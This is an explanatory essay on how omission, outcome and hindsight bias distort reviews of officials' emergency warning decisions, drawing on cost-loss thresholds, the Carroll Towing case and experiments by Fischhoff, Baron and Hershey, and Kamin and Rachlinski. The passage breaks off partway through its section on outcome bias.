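# Omission bias, outcome bias and hindsight bias in judging officials' emergency decisions

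## What a fair judgment of an emergency decision requires

Omission bias, outcome bias and hindsight bias are three errors psychologists have found in how people judge others' decisions. They matter in public life because officials often have to respond to warnings that may be wrong. A forecaster tells a mayor that the river could top its levee tonight, or an engineer reports that a bridge (or, lately, an AI system) could fail dangerously. The official can escalate, which means treating the warning as an emergency, for example by alerting the public, evacuating, convening leaders or ordering a halt. Or she can hold, either by deciding not to escalate or by letting the hours pass without a decision. Later a reviewer, who may be a judge, a member of an inquiry, a journalist or a voter, judges what she did already knowing the outcome, which she could not have known.

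To see what the biases distort, it helps to have the undistorted judgment first.

### The four results and the action threshold

The official either escalates or holds, and the feared event either occurs or does not, so there are four possible results. Designers of warning systems in many fields arrange these results in a two-by-two grid. *Toward robust early-warning models* (2015), which is about warning policymakers of crises, labels the cells "correct call", "false alarm", "missed crisis" and "correct silence". The version below adds costs for an invented river town.

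| | The flood comes | No flood comes |
|---|---|---|
| **Official escalates** | Justified alarm: cost 10 | False alarm: cost 10 |
| **Official holds** | Missed warning: cost 400 | Justified quiet: cost 0 |

Evacuating the town causes a loss of 10 units and averts a loss of 400 if the river floods. The loss from evacuating is the same whether or not the river floods. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) makes the same simplifying assumption about military alerts, and also sets the loss from a correct non-alert at zero.

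"Justified" in this table describes only the result. If an official faces a 30% risk of flood, does nothing, and no flood comes, her case falls in the "justified quiet" cell even though she decided badly.

Let p be the official's best estimate, at the time, of the probability of a flood. Escalating costs 10 whatever happens. Holding costs 400 if there is a flood and nothing otherwise, so it costs 400p on average. Escalating is therefore cheaper on average when p is above 10/400, or 2.5%. In general, if C is the cost of escalating and L is the loss it averts, the official should escalate when p × L > C, or p > C/L. The ratio C/L is the action threshold.

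*Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather* (Howard, Klockow-McClain and colleagues, 2021) traces this rule in meteorology to a 1952 paper by Thompson, who assumed that protection removes the whole loss. In 1976, Murphy extended the rule to protection that removes only part of the loss. In his version, L stands for the part that action can prevent.

The probability of harm that justifies a warning can be low. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) calculates it for Aesop's shepherd boy. Six villagers who stop work for an hour, at $10 each, lose $60. Three sheep at $200 each are worth $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. If he does, as many as 90% of his cries could be false, but Aesop's villagers stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

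Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, write the threshold differently, as the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. In their invented flood town, a miss counts as no worse than a false alarm when the river covers a causeway, three times as bad when it closes the primary school, and four times as bad when it cuts off a third of the town. The thresholds are therefore 50%, 25% and 20%. Their formula is equivalent to C/L if "the cost of a miss" means the extra harm compared with having warned in time. In the river town above, that extra harm is 400 minus 10, or 390, and 10/(10 + 390) is again 2.5%.

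### Official A and Official B

Two officials in towns like this one face different risks.

Official A's forecast gives a 5% chance of flood. Holding would cost 20 on average and evacuating costs 10, so she should evacuate. If a hundred officials in her position all evacuate, the evacuations cost 1,000 in total, and about 95 of them are false alarms. If all hundred hold, about five towns flood unprepared, at a cost of 2,000.

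Official B has a forecast that gives a 1% chance of a flood. Holding costs 4 on average and evacuating still costs 10, so he should hold. If a hundred officials in his position all hold, about one town will flood, at a cost of 400. Evacuating all hundred towns to protect that one would cost 1,000.

So the sound policy for A produces a long run of apparent mistakes, and the sound policy for B occasionally allows a disaster that an order could have prevented. Neither result shows that the policy was wrong. Warning services routinely work under such conditions. Howard and colleagues give a false alarm rate of 70% for American tornado warnings. Reviewers also see a biased sample of decisions. Baron and Hershey (1988) observe in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* that we do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. An inquiry will examine the one B whose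 town flooded, but nobody will examine the 99 whose towns did not.

### The Learned Hand test

American negligence law has nearly the same rule, which comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a Second Circuit case about a barge. In January 1944 the Anna C, carrying flour, broke adrift from a pier in New York harbour after men from a tug had readjusted its lines. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge, and it sank. Tugs nearby had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the bargee, the man who looked after the barge, had gone ashore the evening before. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the bargee's absence was a fault on the owner's side.

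Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand noted that the probability is higher when a storm threatens or when crews are constantly shifting barges in a crowded harbour. He also considered the burden on the bargee, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court held that the owner should have had a man aboard during working hours, and left the owner to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

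Hand's inequality is the same as the action threshold if the burden is the cost of evacuating. By this test, Official A had a duty to evacuate her town, since 10 is less than 5% of 400, but Official B had no such duty, since 10 is more than 1% of 400. Hand was concerned with precautions that someone failed to take, whereas the action threshold also identifies precautions that were not worth their cost. An official who evacuates at a 1% risk has therefore made a mistake by the threshold, but not by Hand's formula as he stated it.

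Both rules apply ex ante, to the situation as it stood before anyone knew the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) stress in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* that this is awkward for courts, which necessarily judge ex post, after the harm. In their mock case about a city's flood precautions, 24% of participants judging beforehand favoured the precaution, while 57% of those judging afterwards thought the city should have taken it.

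Evidence suggests that ordinary people, not only decision theorists, accept the ex ante standard. The participants whom Baron and Hershey asked about it felt that outcomes should not count in rating a decision, although they then let outcomes count anyway. *No luck for moral luck* (2019), published in *Cognition*, reports that when people compare a lucky and an unlucky agent side by side, the vast majority find the two equally blameworthy. The standard also appears in practical advice from the Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019), which tells staff reviewing cases to consider what the decision maker knew at the time before giving feedback.

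### Where the threshold is open to dispute

The 2.5% figure is only as accurate as the 10 and the 400 used to calculate it. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) states that its threshold for closing a bridge is not a universal recommendation, because it depends on assumed costs of reconstruction, lost lives and disrupted traffic, which vary by region. The probability must also be accurate. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) derives the same C/L rule for a perfectly calibrated forecast, meaning one where events given a 5% chance happen 5% of the time, but does not use the result directly as an operating threshold.

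Roulston and Smith model a public that complies less as false alarms mount up. In their simplest version, where forecasts of every probability are equally common and the share of people who comply equals the warning threshold, the best threshold for a cheap precaution rises to about 58%. This is close to the 60% that the UK Met Office then used for early warnings of severe weather. So if Official A held off at 5%, she might have the defence that another false alarm would have made people less likely to follow the next order. But she would need evidence that this was true of her town. When Roulston and Smith make high-probability forecasts rare and the public very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5% of the expected cost.

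The calculation is also open to a moral objection, because it adds up small burdens on many people and compares the total with large losses to a few. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* argues that this relies on a controversial ethics of aggregation. It proposes comparing individuals in pairs, starting with the person who bears the heaviest burden and the person who faces the highest expected loss. This could change the verdict on Official B. Suppose one resident of his town lives in a basement and would certainly drown in a flood, so she faces a 1% chance of death. The heaviest burden that evacuation places on anyone else may be a shopkeeper's loss of a few days' trade. On that comparison, B should probably have evacuated at least her.

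Finally, the threshold minimises average cost, which suits an agency that makes hundreds of decisions better than a mayor who makes one. Stephenson (2025) therefore calculates the variance of losses in the cost-loss setting as well as their expected value. A town that dreads a ruinous loss might reasonably pay 10 to remove a 1% chance of losing 400, even though the expected loss is only 4, much as people buy insurance.

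These arguments are all about where the threshold should lie, and a reviewer may take any side in them as long as knowing about the flood doesn't influence the choice. Like the probability, the costs and the attitude to risk have to be those the official had reason to adopt at the time.

### What each bias does to the judgment of A and B

Outcome bias is judging a decision by its result even when the reviewer knows everything the official knew. Suppose Official A's town stays dry. The reviewer accepts that the flood risk was 5%, and may agree that this was above the threshold for evacuating, but still rates the evacuation lower than if the river had flooded. The reviewer also accepts that the risk in Official B's case was 1%, but still holds the flood against him.

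Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to overestimate how likely or foreseeable it was beforehand. After the flood in B's town, the warning signs seem to have been obvious, and the reviewer comes to believe that the risk must have looked more like 8%. At 8% B should have evacuated, so the reviewer condemns him. The reviewer's only mistake is the 8% estimate. After a dry night in A's town, the same bias lowers the estimate. If the reviewer comes to think that the risk was never more than 2%, it falls below the threshold for evacuation, and A's decision to evacuate looks like panic.

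Hindsight bias and outcome bias are easy to confuse because they usually push the verdict in the same direction. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, for example, describes outcome bias as leading us to assume that people who cause accidents have been careless. But that assumption might come from an inflated probability, in which case it would be hindsight bias. Baron and Hershey distinguish more strictly between an outcome's direct effect on the rating and its indirect effect through the judged probability, and they isolate the direct effect by telling participants the probabilities. The practical test is to ask the reviewer what risk B faced. If the true risk was 1%, an answer of "about 8%" points to hindsight bias. An answer of "1%, and he should have evacuated" shows outcome bias, provided the reviewer does not dispute the costs. Showing reviewers the true probability may correct hindsight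 bias, but it won't help a reviewer who already accepts that probability.

A reviewer can sometimes fairly use an outcome as evidence of what the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey distinguish information that only the decision maker had, information that only the judge has, and information that both have. The outcome can be fair evidence of the first kind. Suppose B's file is missing, and the reviewer thinks it equally likely that the forecasters had told him 1% or 10%. A flood is ten times as likely under the higher forecast, so after a flood the reviewer should be about 91% confident that B had heard 10%. If the file then turns up and shows 1%, the reviewer should drop that inference. Researchers still dispute how much of the ordinary effect of outcomes on blame is legitimate in this way. Nobes et al. (2023) find that worse outcomes lead people to see more negligence, and discuss both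 hindsight bias and more rational updating as explanations.

Outcomes are also fair evidence over a long series of cases. If A's 5% forecasts are sound and her hundred cases are independent, the chance of one flood or none is only about 4%. Such a result would be a reason to examine the forecasts closely, though a single dry night would give hardly any reason to do so.

Omission bias is judging harm done by acting as worse than equal harm allowed by not acting. The harm of 10 from A's evacuation may include deaths, such as those from a crash on the road out or of a hospital patient who does not survive the move. A reviewer with omission bias gives those deaths more weight than the same number of drownings in a town where the official did not evacuate. Suppose he gives every harm that comes from acting three times its proper weight. He then counts the evacuation's harm as 30, which raises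 the threshold to 7.5%, and he condemns A, who acted at 5%, for an order she was right to give. B's decision to hold looks even better to him. Unlike the other two biases, omission bias does not require knowing the outcome, so it can distort the official's own choice on the night as easily as the reviewer's later verdict.

### The order of the reviewer's questions

A reviewer who wants to avoid all this can take the questions in the following order.

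1. What could the official have known? The reviewer reconstructs the probability and the costs, as far as possible from records that predate the outcome. Hindsight bias does its damage here.
2. Was the decision sound, given that? This means comparing the probability with the threshold and leaving the result out of it. Outcome bias is the danger.
3. Would the reviewer judge acting and holding alike? One check is to imagine the same harm arriving by the other route, through an order instead of the lack of one, and to see whether the verdict changes.
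4. What was the official's duty?

A lawyer would put duty first, since a plaintiff in a negligence suit has to prove a duty, a breach of it, causation and damage. A reviewer can consider duty last, because it sometimes overrides the answers to the other questions. If the county's written protocol had required evacuation at any risk above 0.5%, Official B broke it by not evacuating at 1%, even if his arithmetic was good, and any objection to the threshold should be directed at whoever wrote the protocol. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* goes further for intelligence analysts, who must weigh losses and risks as their principal would and keep their own preferences out of the warning. Taggart and Wilke want warning services to tell forecasters in advance how much each kind of error will count against them.

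How an omission should be judged also depends on whether the person had a duty to act. A passer-by who lets a stranger's barge sink may not be legally liable, but the owner of the Anna C was at fault for something his side failed to do, because looking after the barge was his job. An official whose job is to protect a town is in the same position as the owner, so "I only let it happen" is a poor defence for her.

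Finding that an official decided well does not settle what should happen to her. Kneer and Skoczeń (2022), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, treat the effect of outcomes on blame as a bias but decline to say the same of their effect on deserved punishment. Baron and Hershey allow that there can be good reasons to punish more severely when the consequences are worse. A reviewer may therefore have to report that B was right to hold, and leave others to decide whether he keeps his post.

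## How hindsight bias changes what seems to have been knowable

To judge what an official could have known, a reviewer has to estimate how likely an outcome was before the event, despite already knowing what happened. Psychologists have studied this task since the 1970s, and most of their experiments find that people overestimate the probability of the outcome that occurred.

### Fischhoff's experiments

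Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments on hindsight bias in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted the paper as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He gave students a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know about. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they knew the mountains, and the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Other passages described a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy patients.

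Each passage came with four possible outcomes. One group of students read the passage alone. Four other groups read it with a final sentence that stated one of the outcomes as fact, so three of those four groups read something false. Everyone then divided 100% among the four outcomes in the light of the passage. One set of students gave these average answers for the Gurkha war:

| Outcome | Students who read no outcome | Students who read that this outcome occurred |
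|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across the passages and groups, and in every one, students who had read the reported outcome rated it more likely on average. The increase averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. But only 2.1% of the students who had read an outcome gave it a probability of 100%.

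The students also rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. Those who had read of a British victory rated the officers' hard-won caution 5.78, compared with 4.11 among those who had read of a Gurkha victory. An inquiry could easily make the same mistake with documents. After a flood, a memo about seepage in the levee looks like the most important page in the file, but it would look like one memo among many if there had been no flood.

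These students were not obviously wrong. Nobody knows the true probability of a British victory in 1814, and Fischhoff concedes that someone who had already seen several identical wars could properly learn from the result of another. In his other two experiments, he avoided this difficulty by asking questions that had right answers. In one, he asked 80 students to read an outcome and then answer as they would have if they had not known it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than did students who really did not know it, which is not significantly less than the earlier 10.8. In the other, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who had not known the outcome, had answered, and the difference was 8.7 points.

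That last task is close to a reviewer's. A reviewer has to say how a situation looked to someone who did not know the outcome. Anything the reviewer has learned from the outcome about rivers or wars doesn't help, because the other person had not learned it.

### Three forms of the bias, and what causes them

In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) divide the bias into three forms. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own earlier forecast, inevitability is the sense that no other outcome was possible, and foreseeability is the sense that one could have predicted the event oneself. Different people in the same review can show different forms. A forecaster giving evidence may misremember the figure he gave the mayor. An engineer who has worked out how the levee failed may come to think that it was bound to fail. The reviewer may feel that he would have seen the flood coming, and hold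 the mayor to that standard.

The clearest evidence that hindsight distorts memory comes from a study by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher estimates than they had for events they believed had happened, and lower ones for events that had not happened.

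Fischhoff's preferred explanation for hindsight bias was that people absorb the outcome into everything else they know about the event, so quickly that they do not notice the change. Later psychologists call this knowledge updating, in which new information strengthens the memories that fit it and leaves the others dormant. Roese and Vohs cite an experiment in which people read about a date, and some read a version that ended in rape. A week later, those who had read that ending misremembered earlier details in ways that fitted it. Reviewers should therefore worry that witnesses may misremember facts as well as forecasts.

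On this account, hindsight bias is a by-product of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a preprint on a replication, describes the experiment by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur (2023) that best supports the idea. People's memories of their earlier estimates shifted even when they had learned only the true values of other, similar objects, and their estimates for new objects also improved. A forecaster who learns from a flood may, because of that learning, misremember what he thought before it.

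Hindsight bias also arises because people look for a causal story that ends in the event. Roese and Vohs report that the better the story, the greater the bias. Fischhoff compared this to solving a maze backwards, which hides the wrong turnings that someone entering from the front could have taken. When someone traces a flood back from the broken levee to the saturated bank and then to a wet month, there seems to have been only one possible path, even though on the night the wet month could have led to many outcomes.

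When an explanation comes readily to mind, people also take that ease as a sign that the event was likely. Motives affect their judgment too. Roese and Vohs suggest that after a bad result, people who were in control tend to say they could never have seen it coming, while bystanders say they knew it would happen. If so, the mayor and her reviewer will err in opposite directions, and there's no reason to think the truth lies halfway between them.

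Roese and Vohs match these causes to the three forms, with knowledge updating contributing mainly to memory distortion and explanation mainly to a sense of inevitability. They admit that the evidence for this scheme is sparse. Still, it seems safe to conclude that correcting a witness's memory will not necessarily stop anyone from thinking the event was inevitable.

### How large the effect is

Researchers usually give the size of the bias as d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39. If estimates follow a bell curve, this means the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of people who don't. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, reviewed 122 studies and found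 a correlation of 0.17, which converts to a d of about 0.35. They called the effect small and calculated that it might change no one's decisions, and would change those of at most 7% to 27% of people, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome.

Both reviews found larger effects for almanac questions, such as how far apart two cities are, than for other material. Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. An inquiry into a real disaster involves neither almanac questions nor neutral outcomes, so the effect there may be smaller than the average of 0.39.

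Replications of the original work have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated with 890 people the experiment in which Fischhoff's students answered as if they did not know the outcome. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, gives their average effect as 0.60. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran a preregistered replication of the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the outcome. When they pooled all their comparisons in an exploratory analysis, the effect size (d) was only 0.12.

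FORRT's atlas lists one successful replication of this paper and two failed ones. The second failure, Pinto (2024), also looked at depressive symptoms, and the atlas's quotation from it nearly matches a sentence in the Brazilian abstract, so Pinto and the Brazilian study may well describe the same data. In that case there is one large success and one smaller failure, whose result was still in the predicted direction. Nobody has explained why the two samples differ so much. Two meta-analyses and a large replication support Fischhoff's basic finding, but a reviewer should not assume that every person shows the bias or that its size is always ten points.

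### Jurors and judges

Even a modest shift in an estimate can reverse a verdict if the estimate is near the threshold, as it was in the case about a city's flood precautions that Kamin and Rachlinski gave their participants.

They took the outline from a real accident, retold in Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*. On a January night in 1959, an ice jam tore a freighter full of wheat from its moorings on the Buffalo River. The freighter pulled a second ship loose, and the two wedged against a bridge that nobody had raised in time. Ice piled up behind them, and the river flooded for miles.

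The experiment concerns whether the city of Duluth should pay an operator to watch a drawbridge through the winter, when no ships pass. The operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood caused by ice or debris under the bridge would cost $1,000,000. The action threshold is therefore a 10% chance of a flood each year, which the instructions stated explicitly.

Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates each watched a half-hour slide show voiced by actors. Some saw a planning committee that had yet to decide whether to hire a bridge operator. The rest saw a trial in which a flooded bakery was suing the city, which had declined to hire one. A barge had lodged under the bridge in the first winter. The witnesses gave nearly the same testimony in both versions. The river had risen to dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. A retired dock inspector remembered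 boats breaking loose in winter four or five times in 40 years, and the current inspector had seen none in ten.

Of the 25 students on the committee, 6 (24%) wanted to hire the operator. Of the 51 at the trial, 29 (57%) held the city responsible. The two most common estimates in the whole experiment were 5%, from 14 students, and 15%, from 11. Because so many estimates were just above or below 10%, knowing about the flood could change a student's decision without changing the estimate much.

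The judge also reminded half of the trial participants that hindsight vision is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways in which events could have gone differently. This instruction made no difference, as 14 of the 25 participants who heard it held the city liable, compared with 15 of the 26 who did not. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that participants missed the instruction or did not carry it out, since they only had to think of alternatives, not state any.

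A trial is about blame and a committee meeting is not, so the setting may have contributed to the difference. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that both groups had to base their decision on the probability, and that the trial group gave higher probabilities. Weak advocacy for the city probably doesn't explain the difference, since participants thought the city's lawyer argued better than his counterpart on the committee.

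The other, more troubling reason is that some jurors may have first decided that the city should pay and then chosen a figure above 10% to match. Jurors who decided against the city gave an average estimate of 17.8%, hardly more than the 15.9% given by committee members who wanted the operator. Jurors who decided for the city and committee members who did not want the operator also gave similar estimates. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that their data cannot rule this explanation out, although they doubt that it accounts for the verdicts. If it is right, a reviewer's estimate of the risk may partly be an excuse for his verdict, and asking him for it is a less reliable test of hindsight bias than it seems.

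Hastie, Schkade and Payne tested adults eligible for jury service instead of students in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases* (1999). A third of them watched a video about a stretch of railway track that had been declared hazardous, and judged whether the railroad should obey an order to stop running trains on it. The others learned that an accident had followed, and judged whether the railroad was liable for punitive damages. Judgments made in foresight and hindsight differed dramatically on almost every measure. Participants acting as jurors showed slightly less bias in their liability judgments than those giving a personal opinion.

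The researchers also varied the damage, from $240,000 to $24 million, and this had no effect. If anger at the size of the loss had driven the verdicts, the larger accident should have produced harsher ones. Knowing that an accident had happened seems to have been enough to make the verdicts harsher. But the comparison is rougher than in the Duluth case, because whether to obey a safety order is a different question from whether to impose punitive damages.

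Oeberst and Goeckenjan found hindsight bias even in professional judges, whose job includes disregarding what the defendant could not have known. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises their experiment, in which 84 German judges read a criminal negligence case either with or without its outcome. Those who knew the outcome considered the harm more foreseeable and found negligence more often. A statistical analysis indicated that they found negligence more often because they considered the harm more foreseeable.

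These judges were about 31 years old on average and had at most eight years' experience, so the result may not hold for a senior judge who chairs an inquiry. However, it is unclear whether experience reduces hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs note that the 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to a smaller bias, while the 2004 one, which defined expertise more strictly, found no relation.

Oeberst and Goeckenjan also asked whether some general kind of harm had been foreseeable, and the two groups of judges did not differ significantly in their answers. The researchers think the question may have been too vague to mean the same thing to both groups. Still, the result suggests that hindsight may affect judgments about general and specific harms differently. For example, it may not have the same effect on whether people think a mayor could have foreseen a flood this spring as on whether they think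 she could have foreseen that the east levee would fail on Tuesday night.

### After a quiet night

Most of this research concerns disasters, but hindsight bias also occurs when a feared event doesn't happen. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) reports a survey of 973 Americans in November 2001, two months after the attacks on New York and Washington. Respondents estimated how likely they were to suffer various terror-related events in the next twelve months, such as being injured in an attack. The follow-up, *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2005), traced how such judgments had changed by late 2002. The year had been quieter than people feared, and respondents remembered their earlier risk estimates as lower than they had been.

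This affects how people now judge anyone who raised an alarm in 2001. A citizen who now believes he was never very worried will find the precautions of that autumn excessive, and will not realise that he might have demanded them at the time.

The same may happen even when disaster came close. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events*, a field and laboratory study of failed attacks, finds that as time passes, people see less risk of similar events and come to think the attack was further from succeeding. If a river stopped a few inches below the top of a levee, people could likewise come to think that a flood was less close than it was, and that the evacuation was less justified.

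Hindsight bias can therefore lead reviewers to condemn both Official A and Official B, whose towns had an action threshold of 2.5%. A evacuated her town when the flood risk was 5%, and it stayed dry, so a reviewer who remembers the risk as 2% will think she overreacted. B did not evacuate when the risk was 1%, and his town flooded, so a reviewer who remembers the risk as 6% will think he was negligent.

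In Fischhoff's first experiment, hearing that an outcome had occurred multiplied its odds by 1.96 on average, and by between 1.2 and 3.5 for particular outcomes. The average multiple would raise B's 1% to about 1.9%, which would not be enough to condemn him. The largest would raise it to 3.4%, which would. Reaching 6% would require a multiple of more than six, larger than any Fischhoff observed, although a rise of five points is fairly small when the shift is measured in percentage points. The least likely outcome in the experiment had a starting estimate of 6.3%, so we cannot tell from these data which measure applies at 1%.

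For A, the outcome was a dry night, which had been 95% likely. If hindsight doubles its odds, it seems 97.4% likely and the chance of a flood seems to be 2.6%, which barely justifies her evacuation. With a slightly larger shift, the evacuation would seem unjustified. But Fischhoff found that the more expected an outcome was, the less its occurrence changed the odds people gave it, and everyone expected a dry night. On this evidence, hindsight bias is a greater risk to B than to A, although neither is safe.

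### When the event was a great surprise

A very surprising disaster may not protect the official from hindsight bias, even if everyone remembers being astonished. Some studies find that the bias shrinks for surprising events, or even reverses, so that people who know the outcome call it less foreseeable than people who don't. But in Fischhoff's experiment, learning the outcome raised its judged probability most when the outcome was least likely.

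Roese and Vohs offer a way to reconcile these findings. They read the literature as showing that surprise increases the bias only if people manage to explain the event. Surprise prompts people to look for causes, and if they find them, the event seems to have been predictable. Otherwise it still seems surprising. Fischhoff's passages may have made causes easy to find, since they contained facts that fitted any of the four endings.

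A long inquiry may strengthen hindsight bias against an official, because explaining a disaster can make it seem foreseeable. On the morning after the flood, nobody in B's town can say why the levee gave way, and most people may accept that he could not have known it would. A year later, engineers have traced the failure to a badly filled trench and found the contractor's invoice. These findings will make the levee safer, but they may also make people think everyone should have seen the failure coming. The experiments suggest that opinion would shift in this way, but no study cited here has followed an actual inquiry to check.

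### What a reviewer can do

Telling reviewers about hindsight bias is the easiest remedy, but it does not work. The thesis *I knew it all along* describes a 1977 experiment in which participants still showed the bias after Fischhoff explained it and told them to avoid it. His retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warnings have no discernible effect and that helping people to reconstruct past perspectives "might help". Kamin and Rachlinski review studies in which rewards for accuracy and appeals to try harder also failed. Thinking longer does not help either. Oeberst and Goeckenjan argue that the bias comes from careful causal reasoning and tends not to appear when people lack the mental capacity to reason about causes. Hiding the outcome would remove the problem, but people investigating a flood usually already know that it happened.

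A reviewer can rebuild the full stream of warnings, including the ones that came to nothing. Fischhoff took this concern from the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, whose 1962 book on Pearl Harbor examined the signals American commanders had received before the attack. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear", she wrote. Fischhoff recalls in *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to his early papers, that people blamed Admiral Kimmel for missing signals that had been buried in noise.

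Suppose that B received a memo about seepage on the afternoon before the flood. By itself the memo looks damning. The reviewer then pulls the files for a hundred comparable nights, of which this was the only one that ended in a flood. If similar memos had arrived on 50 of the 99 dry nights, then one memo in 51 came before a flood. That is a risk of about 2%, and B was still right to hold. If they had arrived on only 3 of the dry nights, the figure is one in four, and B should have evacuated at once. The memo is the same in both cases, and only the files from uneventful nights can show which case it was. (One flood is a thin basis for any estimate, of course, so a real reviewer would want more years or more towns.)

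The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Fischhoff's relevance ratings show that knowing the outcome changes which facts people think are important, which is a good reason not to let anyone select the documents with the outcome in mind. But none of the experiments described here tested whether reviewers who see the whole stream make less biased estimates.

Dated records have better support, at least against memory distortion. Someone who forecast a 1% chance may later remember forecasting 6%, but a written record preserves the original figure. Medical News Today (2005) reported that, after the terrorism study, Fischhoff advised people to judge past decisions from historical records rather than memory. It also reported that having participants relive their earlier emotions did not reduce the bias.

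Records of facts are not enough to prevent hindsight bias, however. The students in Fischhoff's experiments had the passage in front of them, and the Duluth jurors received the exhibits on past high water, but both groups still overestimated the probability of the outcome. Neither group had an estimate made before the event. The Duluth witnesses described how often the river had risen and left the jurors to turn this into a probability. An official who wants a fair review later should have the forecaster write down a number, with the date and the reasons, before anyone knows the outcome. If the forecaster gives only words, such as "a serious possibility", the reviewer will have to interpret them, and hindsight can affect that interpretation.

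The remedy with the most direct experimental support is to argue for outcomes that did not occur. Roese and Vohs describe a 1988 study by Arkes and colleagues in which physicians read a patient's symptoms and learned which of several diagnoses had proved correct. Those who had to give a reason why each candidate diagnosis might have been true showed less hindsight bias than their colleagues, though they still showed some. The Duluth judge asked for much the same thinking, but this did not reduce the bias. The obvious difference is that the physicians had to produce reasons.

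Roese and Vohs call this method consistently effective. In the meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, however, studies that tried to reduce the bias did not show smaller effects than the rest. That comparison covers every attempt at reduction, which may include useless warnings along with useful exercises, so it does not refute the physicians' result. It does suggest that a reviewer should expect the method to reduce the bias without eliminating it. Oeberst and Goeckenjan add that nobody had yet tested the method on judges in criminal negligence cases.

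Roese and Vohs recommend asking people for only two or three explanations of an alternative outcome. People who have to produce ten find it hard, and may conclude from the difficulty that the alternative was never likely. The alternatives should also be about how the river might have behaved, not what the mayor might have done. Roese and Vohs report that a counterfactual that singles out one satisfying cause can strengthen the bias, and "If only he had evacuated" does this even though it resembles considering the opposite.

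For B, the reviewer might write down how the rain could have stopped upstream by midnight and how the levee could have held at that height, as it had before. For A, he has to explain in writing how the town that stayed dry could have flooded.

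## How outcome bias confuses a bad result with a bad decision

The remedies for hindsight bias can give the reviewer a better estimate of the risk, but outcome bias can remain. He may accept that the risk in Official B's town was 1% and still think B decided badly, because the town flooded.

### Baron and Hershey's five experiments

To isolate outcome bias, Baron and Hershey told participants both the odds and the result. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates read 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite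 decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

Students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, they rated decisions that succeeded 0.70 points higher than those that failed. Each student rated both versions of every case, and many said they had remembered their first answer and repeated it. The students gave the two versions equal ratings in 46% of the pairs, rated the success higher in 44% and rated the failure higher in 9%.

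The last eight students also said whether they thought outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had still rated successes higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had shown the bias.

In a medical case, a student might suspect that the physician had missed something, so the third experiment used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. If he took the safe $200, he still learned what the gamble would have paid. Students rated the safe choice at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

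People also judge a decision by what would have happened under the alternative. This affects how they judge Official A, who evacuated at a 5% risk. After a dry night, everyone knows that not evacuating would have done no harm.

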